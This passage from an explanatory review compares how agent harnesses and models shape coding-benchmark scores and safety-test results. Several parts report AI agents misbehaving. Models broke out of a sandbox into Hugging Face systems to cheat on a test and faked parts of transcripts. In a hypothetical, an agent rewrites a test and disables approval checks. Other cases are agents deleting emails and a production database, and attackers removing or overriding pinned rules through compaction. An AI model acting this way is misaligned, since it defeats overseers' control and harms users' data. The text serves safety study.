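That leaves nearly one rule in ten missing, because the harness must first recognise what counts as a rule. Chen's method needs a statement to quote, so it doesn't cover expectations a user never states outright. Rules also expire. If Yue had approved the agent's suggestions and told it to go ahead, a harness that kept inserting "don't action until I tell you to" would have given the model conflicting instructions. People who can place text in an agent's context can also exploit compaction to remove rules, or pose as the operator to override a pinned rule.

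A pinned rule is only text that the model usually follows. Chen's larger run had no violations, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 1.4%. gpt-oss-120b deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions right after the user had repeated the rule. A login that let the agent read emails but not delete them would have protected Yue's inbox even if the summary had lost her instruction.

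## Coding agents compared: how much of the score belongs to the model and how much to the harness

Chen separated the effects of two models by trying every pairing of summariser and acting model. Other researchers have tested coding agents in the same way, running several models in several harnesses and counting the tasks each combination solves. Some conclude that the harness often matters more than the model, while others conclude that the model accounts for most of the differences. These scores measure ability, and safety behaviour may not follow the same pattern.

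### The case for the harness

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that scores often vary at least as much between harnesses as between models. Their claim, which they call the Binding Constraint Thesis, applies to models of similar strength on long tasks that require an agent to use tools repeatedly and recover from errors.

Their theoretical argument starts from the agent loop. Because the model receives only the context that the harness builds, the harness determines whether an error message reaches the model, how soon it arrives, and whether the relevant files are still in the context fifty steps later. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it can't correct one that the harness leaves out of its context. This is true, but it overlooks that a capable model with a plain command line can run the tests and reread the files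 on its own initiative, without any special feature in the harness.

To test the thesis, the researchers chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and ran each in three harnesses. The minimal harness had no retries, checks or context compression. The improved one compressed the context and retried failed tool calls. The full one also made the agent check its work at each step, checked for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Each combination of model and harness attempted 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice. The table gives the percentage solved.

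| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) was 7.8 times as large across harnesses as across models. The ranking of the models also changed with the harness, but some of those changes are probably noise. For example, GLM-5.1 led Kimi K2.6 in the minimal harness by one attempt out of 200.

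*How good is your harness?* reaches a similar conclusion from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks: picking the best harness helps about as much as picking the best model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also looked at cost, using results from a public leaderboard with 18 models. For a given price, the harness explained more of the variation in performance than the model did. But most harnesses in their data ran on only one benchmark, so a high score could reflect a good harness or an easy benchmark. They tried to correct for this statistically.

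### The case for the model

In the largest experiment, by contrast, the choice of model affected scores more than the choice of harness. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. They tested each model in a generic harness called Terminus-2 and in one made by the model's developer, such as Claude Code for Claude. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, they found that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. They conclude that harness design can affect performance but is no substitute for a capable model.

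Some reported harness effects may be only random variation between runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a study from Shandong University, measured how much results vary when the same setup is run again. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, describes an early version of the study that ran five models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of code that gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses turned a pass into a fail, or the reverse, on a median of 13% of tasks. Rerunning the same harness also changed the result on 13%.

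On another 447 tasks, which only two of the models attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent scored within 2 points of each other, while OpenCode scored up to 9 points lower. With one model, about half of that gap was associated with runs that ended when the model reached its output limit in the middle of a step. When the model reached the same limit in Claude Code, the harness prompted it to continue.

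In an earlier round of the study, the agents had web access, and in 312 of 439 runs they fetched the human-written fix from GitHub, so the scores didn't really measure the models or the harnesses. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network.

### How Bulut divides the credit

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, applies item response theory, a method from educational testing. Exam boards use it to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Bulut treats the agents as students and the programming tasks as questions. The data are 166 runs from the public records of SWE-bench Verified, submitted between October 2023 and September 2026. Each run covers all 500 tasks, giving 83,000 results. The weakest run solved 0.4% of the tasks and the strongest 79.2%.

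The statistical model adds up three contributions to an agent's ability and subtracts the difficulty of the task:

$$\log\frac{P_{aj}}{1-P_{aj}} = \mu_{m} + \gamma_{s} + \delta_{a} - b_{j}$$

$P_{aj}$ is the probability that agent $a$ solves task $j$, and $b_j$ is the task's difficulty. The agent's ability is the sum of contributions from the model ($\mu_m$), the harness ($\gamma_s$) and the particular pairing of the two ($\delta_a$). When ability equals difficulty, the right side of the equation is 0 and the agent has a 50% chance of solving the task. One extra unit of ability, from any of the three sources, raises that chance to 73%.

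The pairing term includes all the variation that the other two terms leave unexplained. Some of it may come from a harness suiting one model unusually well, but the term also includes random variation between runs and differences that the labels hide, such as a newer version of the harness.

Bulut then estimated how widely each of the three contributions varies and expressed it as a share of the total.

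| Data | Runs | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, where models and harnesses cross | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models and harnesses cross | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness, and 39 of the 65 harnesses ran only one model. Suppose a company's model solves 70% of the tasks in the company's own harness, and neither appears anywhere else. The result could be due to an excellent model in an ordinary harness or the reverse. The statistical method still splits the credit between model and harness, but the split comes mostly from its assumptions about how abilities are distributed.

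For the second row, Bulut removed every run whose model appeared in only one harness or whose harness had run only one model, and repeated this until none remained, which left ten models and ten harnesses. The estimates from so few are rough, with intervals of 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the harness and 2% to 14% for the pairing. The 38% from the first row falls just inside the harness's interval.

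Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives firmer numbers because more than half of its 55 models appear in several harnesses and most runs attempted each task five times. With all runs included, the intervals for the share of the score are 82% to 93% for the model, 4% to 14% for the harness and 2% to 6% for the pairing of the two.

The pairing of model and harness sometimes matters more than its small share suggests. An agent from the software company EPAM solved 53% of the tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's best result, but only 26% with GPT-4o, which solved 38% to 39% in two other harnesses.

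Prediction tests also suggest that the model matters more than the harness. Bulut hid some of the SWE-bench runs and predicted their scores from the rest. The hidden runs included 36 new combinations of a model and a harness that had each appeared separately in the other runs. For these, the full method, which used both the model and the harness, missed by 7.4 points on average. Averaging the same model's other runs missed by 7.2, so knowing the harness did not improve the prediction. On Terminal-Bench, knowing the harness reduced the error slightly, from 4.9 points to 4.1.

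These results don't show what would happen if someone assigned harnesses to models at random, because the teams that submitted the runs chose the two together. The files can also be wrong. Bulut excluded two runs whose records marked all or most tasks as unsolved, although their reported scores were 69.6% and 52.8%. Keeping them would have made the variance attributed to the model-harness pairing more than five times as large.

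### Why both sides can be right

A share of variance depends on how far apart the compared models are. In the following invented scores, the rich harness adds 8 points to every model.

| Model | Plain harness | Rich harness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 68 |
| B | 62 | 70 |
| C | 20 | 28 |

For two numbers, the variance is the square of half the difference between them. The harnesses differ by 8 points, which gives a variance of $4^2 = 16$. Models A and B differ by 2 points, which gives $1^2 = 1$, so a researcher who tests A and B will report that the harness accounts for 16/17 of the variance, or 94%. Models A and C differ by 40 points, which gives $20^2 = 400$, so a researcher who tests A and C will report a harness share of 16/416, or 4%. Both calculations are correct, and the difference between the harnesses is 8 points in both.

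The real studies differ in this way. Zhang and Xu's team picked three models because they were close together. Shi and Lin's team tested models ranging from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and Bulut's SWE-bench runs span three years of progress. If we divide the variance in the nine scores from the Binding Constraint experiment in the same way, the harness accounts for about 88%, the model for 3% and the pairing for the rest. This is nearly the reverse of Bulut's result for Terminal-Bench.

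The same effect explains part of the difference between Bulut's first two rows. The variance between harnesses was fairly similar in both, at 1.19 for all runs and 0.85 for the subset of 35, but the variance between models rose from 1.66 to 5.11. If the models in the subset had varied only as much as those in the full set, the harness's share would have been about 30% instead of 14%.

The choice of harnesses matters too, since including one bad harness raises the share of the score attributed to the harness. Mini-SWE-agent is as minimal as any and performed about as well as Claude Code, whereas the minimal harness of Zhang and colleagues scored at least 8.5 points below their full one. Zhang and colleagues stopped every run after 50 steps, which may have lowered the score of a harness that needs more steps to do the same work. On the hardest tasks in the Shandong study, mini-SWE-agent made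 141 model calls per attempt with one of the models.

Researchers also define the shares differently. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison on medical tasks, counts the effect of the model-harness pairing as part of the harness's share, while Bulut lists it separately. *How good is your harness?* measures the gain from choosing the best option. One outstanding harness can make that gain large even if all the others are alike, which may be why that study and Bulut draw such different conclusions from the same benchmark.

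Bulut's results therefore don't refute the Binding Constraint Thesis, which covers only models of similar strength. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) comes closer to a fair test. Arjmandi ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the same 80 private tasks, testing each model in its own developer's harness and in a neutral one called deepagents.

| Model | Developer's harness | Neutral harness |
|---|---|---|
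| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% |

Changing the harness moved each model's score by 1.25 points, while the two models were 4 to 7 points apart. The model therefore mattered more here, even though both were among the strongest of their time. But the margins of error are wide, and for Opus 4.8 the data are consistent with anything from a 10-point loss to a 7.5-point gain from using Anthropic's harness.

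The near-zero average for Opus 4.8 also combines two large, opposite differences. In Anthropic's harness, the model did 9 points worse on tasks from existing code repositories and 23.7 points better on contest problems. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the pattern. Still, a share of variance is little help to an engineer choosing an agent, who needs the difference in score between the actual candidates on the kind of task the agent will do.

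### Similar scores at very different costs

Harnesses that solve similar numbers of tasks can differ widely in how many tokens they use. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

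Each harness also had its own typical failures, whichever model it ran. Agents in Goose failed mostly because of faulty reasoning, those in OpenHands failed at verification or ran out of turns, and those in OpenCode idled until time ran out. The harness clearly influenced what the agents did, although pass rates alone would barely show it.

Some of the cost comes from text that the harness sends with every call. In the Shandong study, mini-SWE-agent's system prompt and tool descriptions took up 829 tokens, OpenCode's 7,025 and Claude Code's 16,581. Over 100 calls, this is about 1.7 million tokens for Claude Code and 83,000 for mini-SWE-agent. Caching lowered the price of at least 96% of the input in these runs, but the cost per task still differed by up to a factor of three between harnesses.

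A longer prompt doesn't always mean a higher total cost. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent made 141 calls per attempt and cost 15.2 cents, while Claude Code, which has the longer prompt, made 104 calls and cost 14.6 cents.

### Do stronger models need less from the harness?

If capable models can manage their own work, they should lose little in a simple harness. micjm's blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) finds some support for this. It reanalyses data that Ramp, a financial software company, published in a post about using language models as judges. Ramp ran coding agents both in their native harnesses, which their developers supply, and in a generic harness with only a command line. The table shows the three smallest and three largest losses from switching to the generic harness among the 13 models analysed, and each model's score on Artificial Analysis's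 index of general ability.

| Model | Ability index | Native harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

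The strongest models lost the fewest points, but ability explained only about 30% of the variation between models, and the trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Muse Wonder lost 0.8 points and GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8, though their ability scores are nearly the same. The developer may matter as much as ability, since both Claude models in the table did well without their own harness and both GPT models did badly.

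*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that a small model, GLM-5.3-Flash, was the most sensitive to the harness, but in the opposite direction. Its agents received a series of change requests for the same code. GLM-5.3-Flash scored up to 29 points lower in richer harnesses than in mini-SWE-agent and broke working code more often. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 stayed within 5 points of their mini-SWE-agent scores in two of the three richer harnesses. GLM-5.3-Flash ran in harnesses built by other organisations, whereas Ramp's weaker models lost the harness made for them. How well a harness suits a weak model may therefore matter more than how rich it is.

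The strongest evidence against the idea comes from outside coding. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three harnesses on general assistant tasks, such as finding and combining information from the web and from files. Starace had preregistered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness. On the easier tasks, the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the largest gap between harnesses. On the harder tasks, after Starace excluded attempts affected by a software defect, Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap, at 28 points.

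Opus gained most from harnesses that separated planning from execution. Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, so a harness that made them plan may have replaced reasoning they would normally do themselves. The baseline harness also had a different set of tools, which could account for some of the gap.

*Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses and compared each model's score with how much that score varied between harnesses. On one measure of success, models with higher scores varied much less (a correlation of −0.73). On another, there was almost no relationship (+0.16).

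### A Battleship player that seldom calls its model

The harness can do far more than pass messages back and forth. For *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, Jung and Son (2026) built an agent to play a version of Battleship. The agent had 40 shots to find ships covering 14 squares of an 8-by-8 board. It could also ask up to 15 questions about where the ships were, and the information it received was sometimes wrong.

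The basic harness keeps a sample of 500 possible ship layouts, updates it after each result and fires at the square most likely to contain a ship. Before each move, an added planning layer simulates the possible shots and questions and picks the one that should narrow down the layouts most. Neither the basic harness nor the planning layer calls a language model.

In the last version, the harness tracks how well its predictions match what happens. When its confidence stays low, it calls a small language model, Gemma 4, to revise the strategy. The table compares these versions with language models that played alone, over 54 games.

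| Player | Turns with a model call | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout alone | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano alone | 100% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 100% | 77.8% |
| Basic harness | 0% | 50.0% |
| Basic harness with planning | 0% | 74.1% |
| Harness with planning, self-monitoring and Gemma 4 | 4.3% | 53.7% |

Planning raised the win rate from 50.0% to 74.1% without any model calls. The uncertainty intervals for the two rates overlap slightly, contrary to what Jung and Son write, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for a gap that large. The version that could call Gemma 4 won fewer games than planning alone, so the language model added little, at least at that size.

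GPT-5-mini reached about the same level as the planning harness without any of this code, so the skill can be in either the model or the harness. But people could write the planner only because Battleship has fixed rules and a state that a program can represent exactly. A complaint about a cracked screen is harder to represent, though parts of the shop's refund decision could still move into the harness. Code can check whether delivery was less than 30 days ago, and the model would then only have to read the complaint. Replacing the model in such an agent would change fewer decisions.

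### Training a model inside its harness

Skills can also move from the harness into the weights. In reinforcement learning, a developer can run a model inside a harness on thousands of tasks with checkable results, such as bugs whose fixes must pass a set of tests. A program scores each run, and training adjusts the weights so that the outputs from high-scoring runs become more likely. The developer is looking for weights $\theta$ that maximise the average score $R$ in harness $H$:

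$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid \theta, H\big]$$

Because $H$ is part of the formula, the best weights for one harness need not be the best for another. Suppose a model is trained in a harness whose editing tool identifies text by line number. The model will learn to read a file before editing it, because otherwise it gets the numbers wrong and fails the tests. In a harness whose tool requires the text being replaced instead, the model may keep sending line numbers.

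This kind of training can make parts of the harness unnecessary. In *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, McAteer (2026) traces this back to ReAct, an October 2022 technique that prompted a model to alternate between reasoning and acting. Developers later trained models to reason without being prompted to, starting with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. McAteer argues that models keep taking over functions of the harness, which engineers then delete. Anthropic's removal of over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its most advanced models fits this account. Zhang and colleagues disagree about the overall trend, pointing out that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved and that Anthropic redesigned components of Claude Code instead of removing them.

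*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat et al., 2026) changed first the harness and then the weights of the same agent. The agent used gpt-oss-120b to read descriptions of Chinese criminal cases and pick the right charge from 191. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly rewrote the harness while the weights stayed fixed, and accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50.0%. When progress stalled, the system switched to training the weights, and accuracy reached 70.1%.

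The details of this task don't quite support Hebbar and colleagues' claim that weight updates build an intuition for the subject that no harness can provide. Much of the harness's gain came from adding a conventional text classifier, which recognises charges by their patterns of characters. The training then rewarded the model for writing better classification code rather than for understanding the law. The reward came from running that code on the test cases, so the 70.1% probably overstates how well the agent would do on new ones.

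### What happens when someone swaps either part

A model that has learned to work in one harness may do worse in another. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026) asked agents to write tests for code that had changed. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 77.5% of cases in Claude Code and 66.1% in SWE-agent, an academic harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 77.5% in Google's harness and 68.6% in SWE-agent. Failures of SWE-agent itself ended 14.1% of the Claude runs and 10.1% of the Gemini runs, enough to account for both drops. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports that models explore the code 1.5 to 2 times as much in their native harnesses as in a generic one, and score noticeably higher.

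Other results show no such advantage. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did about as well in Arjmandi's neutral harness as in their own, and in the Shandong study DeepSeek's model scored no higher in DeepSeek's harness than in the alternatives. One likely reason is that a generic coding harness consists mostly of a command line, which any model trained for programming has used. A harness with unusual tools or formats would be a harder test of whether models do as well outside their own.

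Replacing the model but keeping the harness can also cause problems, because the harness may contain corrections for the old model's habits. Anthropic wrote a line limiting the length of text for Opus 4.7, but the line also lowered the coding quality of Opus 4.6.

Joint training would also favor companies that own both the model and the harness. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adapt Claude Code to Claude at the same time, while outside developers can only adapt their harness to each finished model. An update to Claude might then make another company's product worse. They say they can't tell from their data whether Anthropic already benefits this way. A close fit between model and harness would help security in one way, because a thief who stole only the weights or only the harness would get less out of the theft.

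The harness can be useful even when it adds nothing to a benchmark score. If a model has learned to plan well, an engineer can delete the planning prompt, and the only loss is that the company renting the model can no longer edit how it plans. Training can't replace a permission check, because the check limits what the agent is allowed to do. Yet removing the check would not change the score in a harness comparison with no dangerous tasks.

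## Safety tests of the same models in different harnesses

Developers often test a model's honesty, fairness and caution by sending it questions without a harness. A shop that rents the model for its refund agent then has to guess whether the scores hold inside its harness.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models from February 2026 on four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. A third set of questions tests whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their opinions. The fourth, a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench, tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. The models answered both directly and in three simple harnesses, for a total of 60,112 scored answers.

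| Condition | How the model answers | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | One call | 75.9% |
| ReAct | Reasons in steps and may use a tool, for up to five rounds | 75.1% |
| Critic | A second call reviews the answer, and the model may revise it once | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | Splits the question, answers the parts in separate calls and combines the results | 68.6% |

ReAct and the critic each lowered the score by less than a point, and a statistical test that Gringras had planned in advance showed that both effects were within 2 points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or one extra failure for every 14 questions.

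The ReAct result is weak evidence about agents that browse the web or send email. The ReAct agent's only tools were a calculator, a notepad and a text search of the question itself, and the model used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs with detailed logs.

The type of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in the results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. A 7-point drop in one of four conditions can't produce a share much larger than 0.5%, so the small share doesn't show that the harness hardly matters. Each answer counts as 1 if safe and 0 if not. With about 73.7% of answers safe, the variance of single answers is 0.737 × 0.263, or about 0.194. The variance of the four averages in the table is about 0.0009, which is less than half a percent of that. The benchmark's share is larger because the benchmarks differ so much in difficulty. When asked directly, models passed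 90.8% of the bias questions but 33.8% of the flattery questions.

### The missing answer options

Much of the map-reduce loss occurred because three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice and the call that split a question usually left out the answer options. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found signs of answer options in 75 of the original questions, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls that answered the parts. The final call, which combined the results, received the full question.

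Suppose a model is told that a grandfather and his grandson visited a phone shop, and is asked which of them struggled with the technology. The correct option is "not enough information". The harness might turn this into "Which age groups find new phones difficult?" Given only that question in one call, the model may reasonably answer that older people do, and it may then choose the grandfather in the final call. DeepSeek V3.2 picked the biased answer to ambiguous questions 2.7% of the time when asked directly and 28.9% of the time under map-reduce.

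Gringras tested the cause by adding the options back to every worker call, with a note to consider them. The table shows the number of safe answers to 200 questions about bias and misconceptions.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
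| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Opus recovered 91% of its loss and Llama 4 recovered none. The added note may also have helped, so the recovery doesn't isolate the effect of the missing options. But a small test supports the explanation. DeepSeek's score on 50 bias questions fell 28 points in Gringras's map-reduce harness and 4 points in one built with the LangChain framework, whose workers also saw the original question.

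Losing the answer options changes what the benchmark measures. A separate experiment gave five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended answers scored 4.8 points higher on bias, 5.7 higher on misconceptions and 19.6 higher on flattery. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the different scoring methods may explain part of each gap.

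These gaps alone can't explain the map-reduce loss. If removing the options only made the questions open-ended, the scores for bias and misconceptions should have risen, but they fell. More likely, the worker calls answered different questions, and the final call had to match their answers to options the worker calls never received. The result is a poor measure of the model's values, though a company that built its product this way would still get the biased answers.

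### Opposite changes behind the average

On the flattery questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model did not simply agree with the user.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
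| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |

The models may have differed in how much they told the workers about the user. Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions for half the items, and Llama 4's did so for a quarter. Opus resisted flattery in 18.7% of cases when its sub-questions mentioned them and in 46.0% when they did not. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results. The user's opinions may also come up more often in questions that invite flattery.

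The map-reduce harness also narrowed Opus's lead over Llama 4 on all four benchmarks combined, from 18.2 points when both models answered directly to 1.8 points. A company that chose Opus for its better safety score would lose most of that advantage by running it in this harness.

The critic's average effect was small because of a similar trade-off. Its instructions included checking for bias, among other faults. With the critic, the share of correct answers rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on ambiguous bias questions, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on those where the text gave the answer, because the models too often declined to name anyone. Gains on flattery and misconceptions offset most of this loss in the overall score.

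Gringras then changed only the wording of the review instructions and kept the number of calls the same. The most forceful warning about bias lowered accuracy on the bias questions in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. The most forceful warning about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six. An engineer who adds a safety reviewer to an agent therefore has to test the exact wording of the reviewer's instructions with the model they plan to use.

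A higher average score can also hide a safety problem. Map-reduce raised the average refusal score by 8.4 points, but three quarters of the test prompts were harmless, so a model could raise its score just by refusing less often. Llama 4 refused 94.4% of the dangerous requests when asked directly and 83.2% under map-reduce.

Gringras built the test software mostly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, which might have favoured that model. If Opus is left out of the average, the loss under map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3.

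### Behaviour as a function of model and harness

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, treat these interactions as the central problem. They write an agent's behaviour as

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

where $M$ is the model, $S$ the harness and $C$ the circumstances of use, such as the users, the task and the human oversight. Suppose two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first answer, while the other's harness makes it ask about allergies and current medication first. The two systems behave differently with identical weights, so no test of $M$ alone can tell them apart.

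The argument is valid, but direct tests of the model can still be useful. If most harnesses change behaviour only slightly, a direct test predicts behaviour in them fairly well. Finding out how much $f$ varies with $S$ requires experiments.

The researchers ran a small test with three models. They compared a plain chatbot with three versions that received extra instructions. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check it, for instance by stating its assumptions. The table shows the average scores.

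| Model | Plain chatbot | Told to clarify first | Told to propose a plan first | Told to help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Each average covers only 12 prompts, but Claude's increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because all 12 answers received the top score. Llama's higher score without instructions could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

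GPT-4o's result is harder to believe, because the paper prints a sample conversation from outside the experiment in which GPT-4o follows the checking instruction well, giving its confidence, its assumptions and ways to verify the answer. Someone should repeat the test and confirm that the instruction reached the model. The paper's "scaffolds" were also only system prompts, so the experiment changed the context but not the rest of the harness.

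### Why answers may not predict actions

Both studies mostly score what a model says, but an agent can also delete files or send money. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's answers about hypothetical situations are poor evidence of how it will act, and they identify four differences between answering and acting.

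The first difference is the input. In a questionnaire, a model might read that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then be asked whether it would. A working agent would find the news in one email among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody would point out the moral choice. The output also differs, because a questionnaire offers a few fixed options, while an agent can combine many harmless-looking steps into a harmful plan. An agent also gets feedback after each step and can adapt to it. Finally, the harness changes how the model reasons by prompting it to plan or giving it a memory.

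These differences show that we need evidence to infer a model's actions from its answers, but not that the inference fails. Some of the paper's evidence is irrelevant. For example, tools make models more accurate, but this doesn't show that they make them less honest. The experiments that compare chat with action are more relevant. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents. In another experiment they cite, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is still preliminary.

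OpenAI measured its models' actions in two harnesses after a security breach in July 2026. The models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for a way to cheat on ExploitGym, a test that asked them to exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a new evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during these tasks. This tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs in ChatGPT's production harness with its system prompt.

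That is a far larger effect than any in Gringras's experiment, and it concerns actions that could do real damage. But OpenAI changed the harness and the system prompt together, so we can't tell which one mattered more. The word "can" also suggests that the figure is a best case, and the ratio alone doesn't give the remaining risk. If the rate fell from 20% to 0.2%, 10,000 runs would still include about 20 break-ins.

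The model may also have had less opportunity to misbehave. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents could become more likely to join in the exploits as they used more reasoning tokens. A product that ends a run sooner might therefore lower the rate of misbehavior without making the model more cautious.

Chen's compaction experiment also scored actions, in the form of tool calls. Compaction, an ordinary harness feature, made agents less safe, whereas OpenAI's production setup made them safer. A safety test in one harness can therefore overestimate or underestimate how safe the same model is in another.

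### Recording the configuration

If a safety result applies to a particular model in a particular harness, readers need to know exactly which model and harness the testers used. Even careful researchers can misidentify the model. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) proposes a standard record. For each release, the record would name the exact versions of the harness and the model, and describe the harness under eight headings, including context, tools, sandbox and permissions. It would also list what may change after release. For each run, it would store the starting configuration, any important changes with who requested and authorised them, and the final state.

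The record of changes matters because some agents can edit their own harness. In one of the paper's examples, an agent rewrites a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a new tool write access, then turns off that tool's approval step. Together, these changes remove most of the checks on the agent, even though each might look minor.

An agent that can turn off an approval step might also be able to leave that change out of the log. Gertler and colleagues therefore want the log stored where the agent can't write to it, and compared with independent observations of the system. They note that in the Hugging Face incident, investigators found that agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, so the recorded commands differed from the ones that ran.

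Claude Code's problems in spring 2026 show why a list of settings isn't enough. A release record would have included the lower default reasoning effort, but it would probably have omitted the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, because the bug was not part of the intended configuration. Gringras recommends tracing how many of the safety-critical instructions reach each model call, which could catch this kind of fault.

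No law that Gertler and colleagues examined requires such a record. The EU's AI Act comes closest. For high-risk systems, it requires automatic logs and technical documentation of how the components fit together, how the developer tested them and which changes the developer planned in advance. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the shop's refund agent would probably fall outside it. Colorado's SB 26-189 requires developers to document automated systems that materially influence consequential decisions. South Korea's AI Basic Act and California's SB 53 have transparency or reporting rules.

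According to Gringras, neither the AI Act nor AI 800-2, a US government document on benchmark testing, calls for repeating safety tests in different harnesses. Leading developers use harnesses when they test for dangerous capabilities, but not for the bias and honesty scores they publish with a model. Gertler and colleagues expect pressure to come sooner from leaderboards that reject results without a harness record and from large buyers that reject agents without one.

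## The PocketOS database deletion: what access rights decide

A record of an agent's configuration can list only the permissions its owner knows about. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent used a credential that PocketOS had not known could delete the database.

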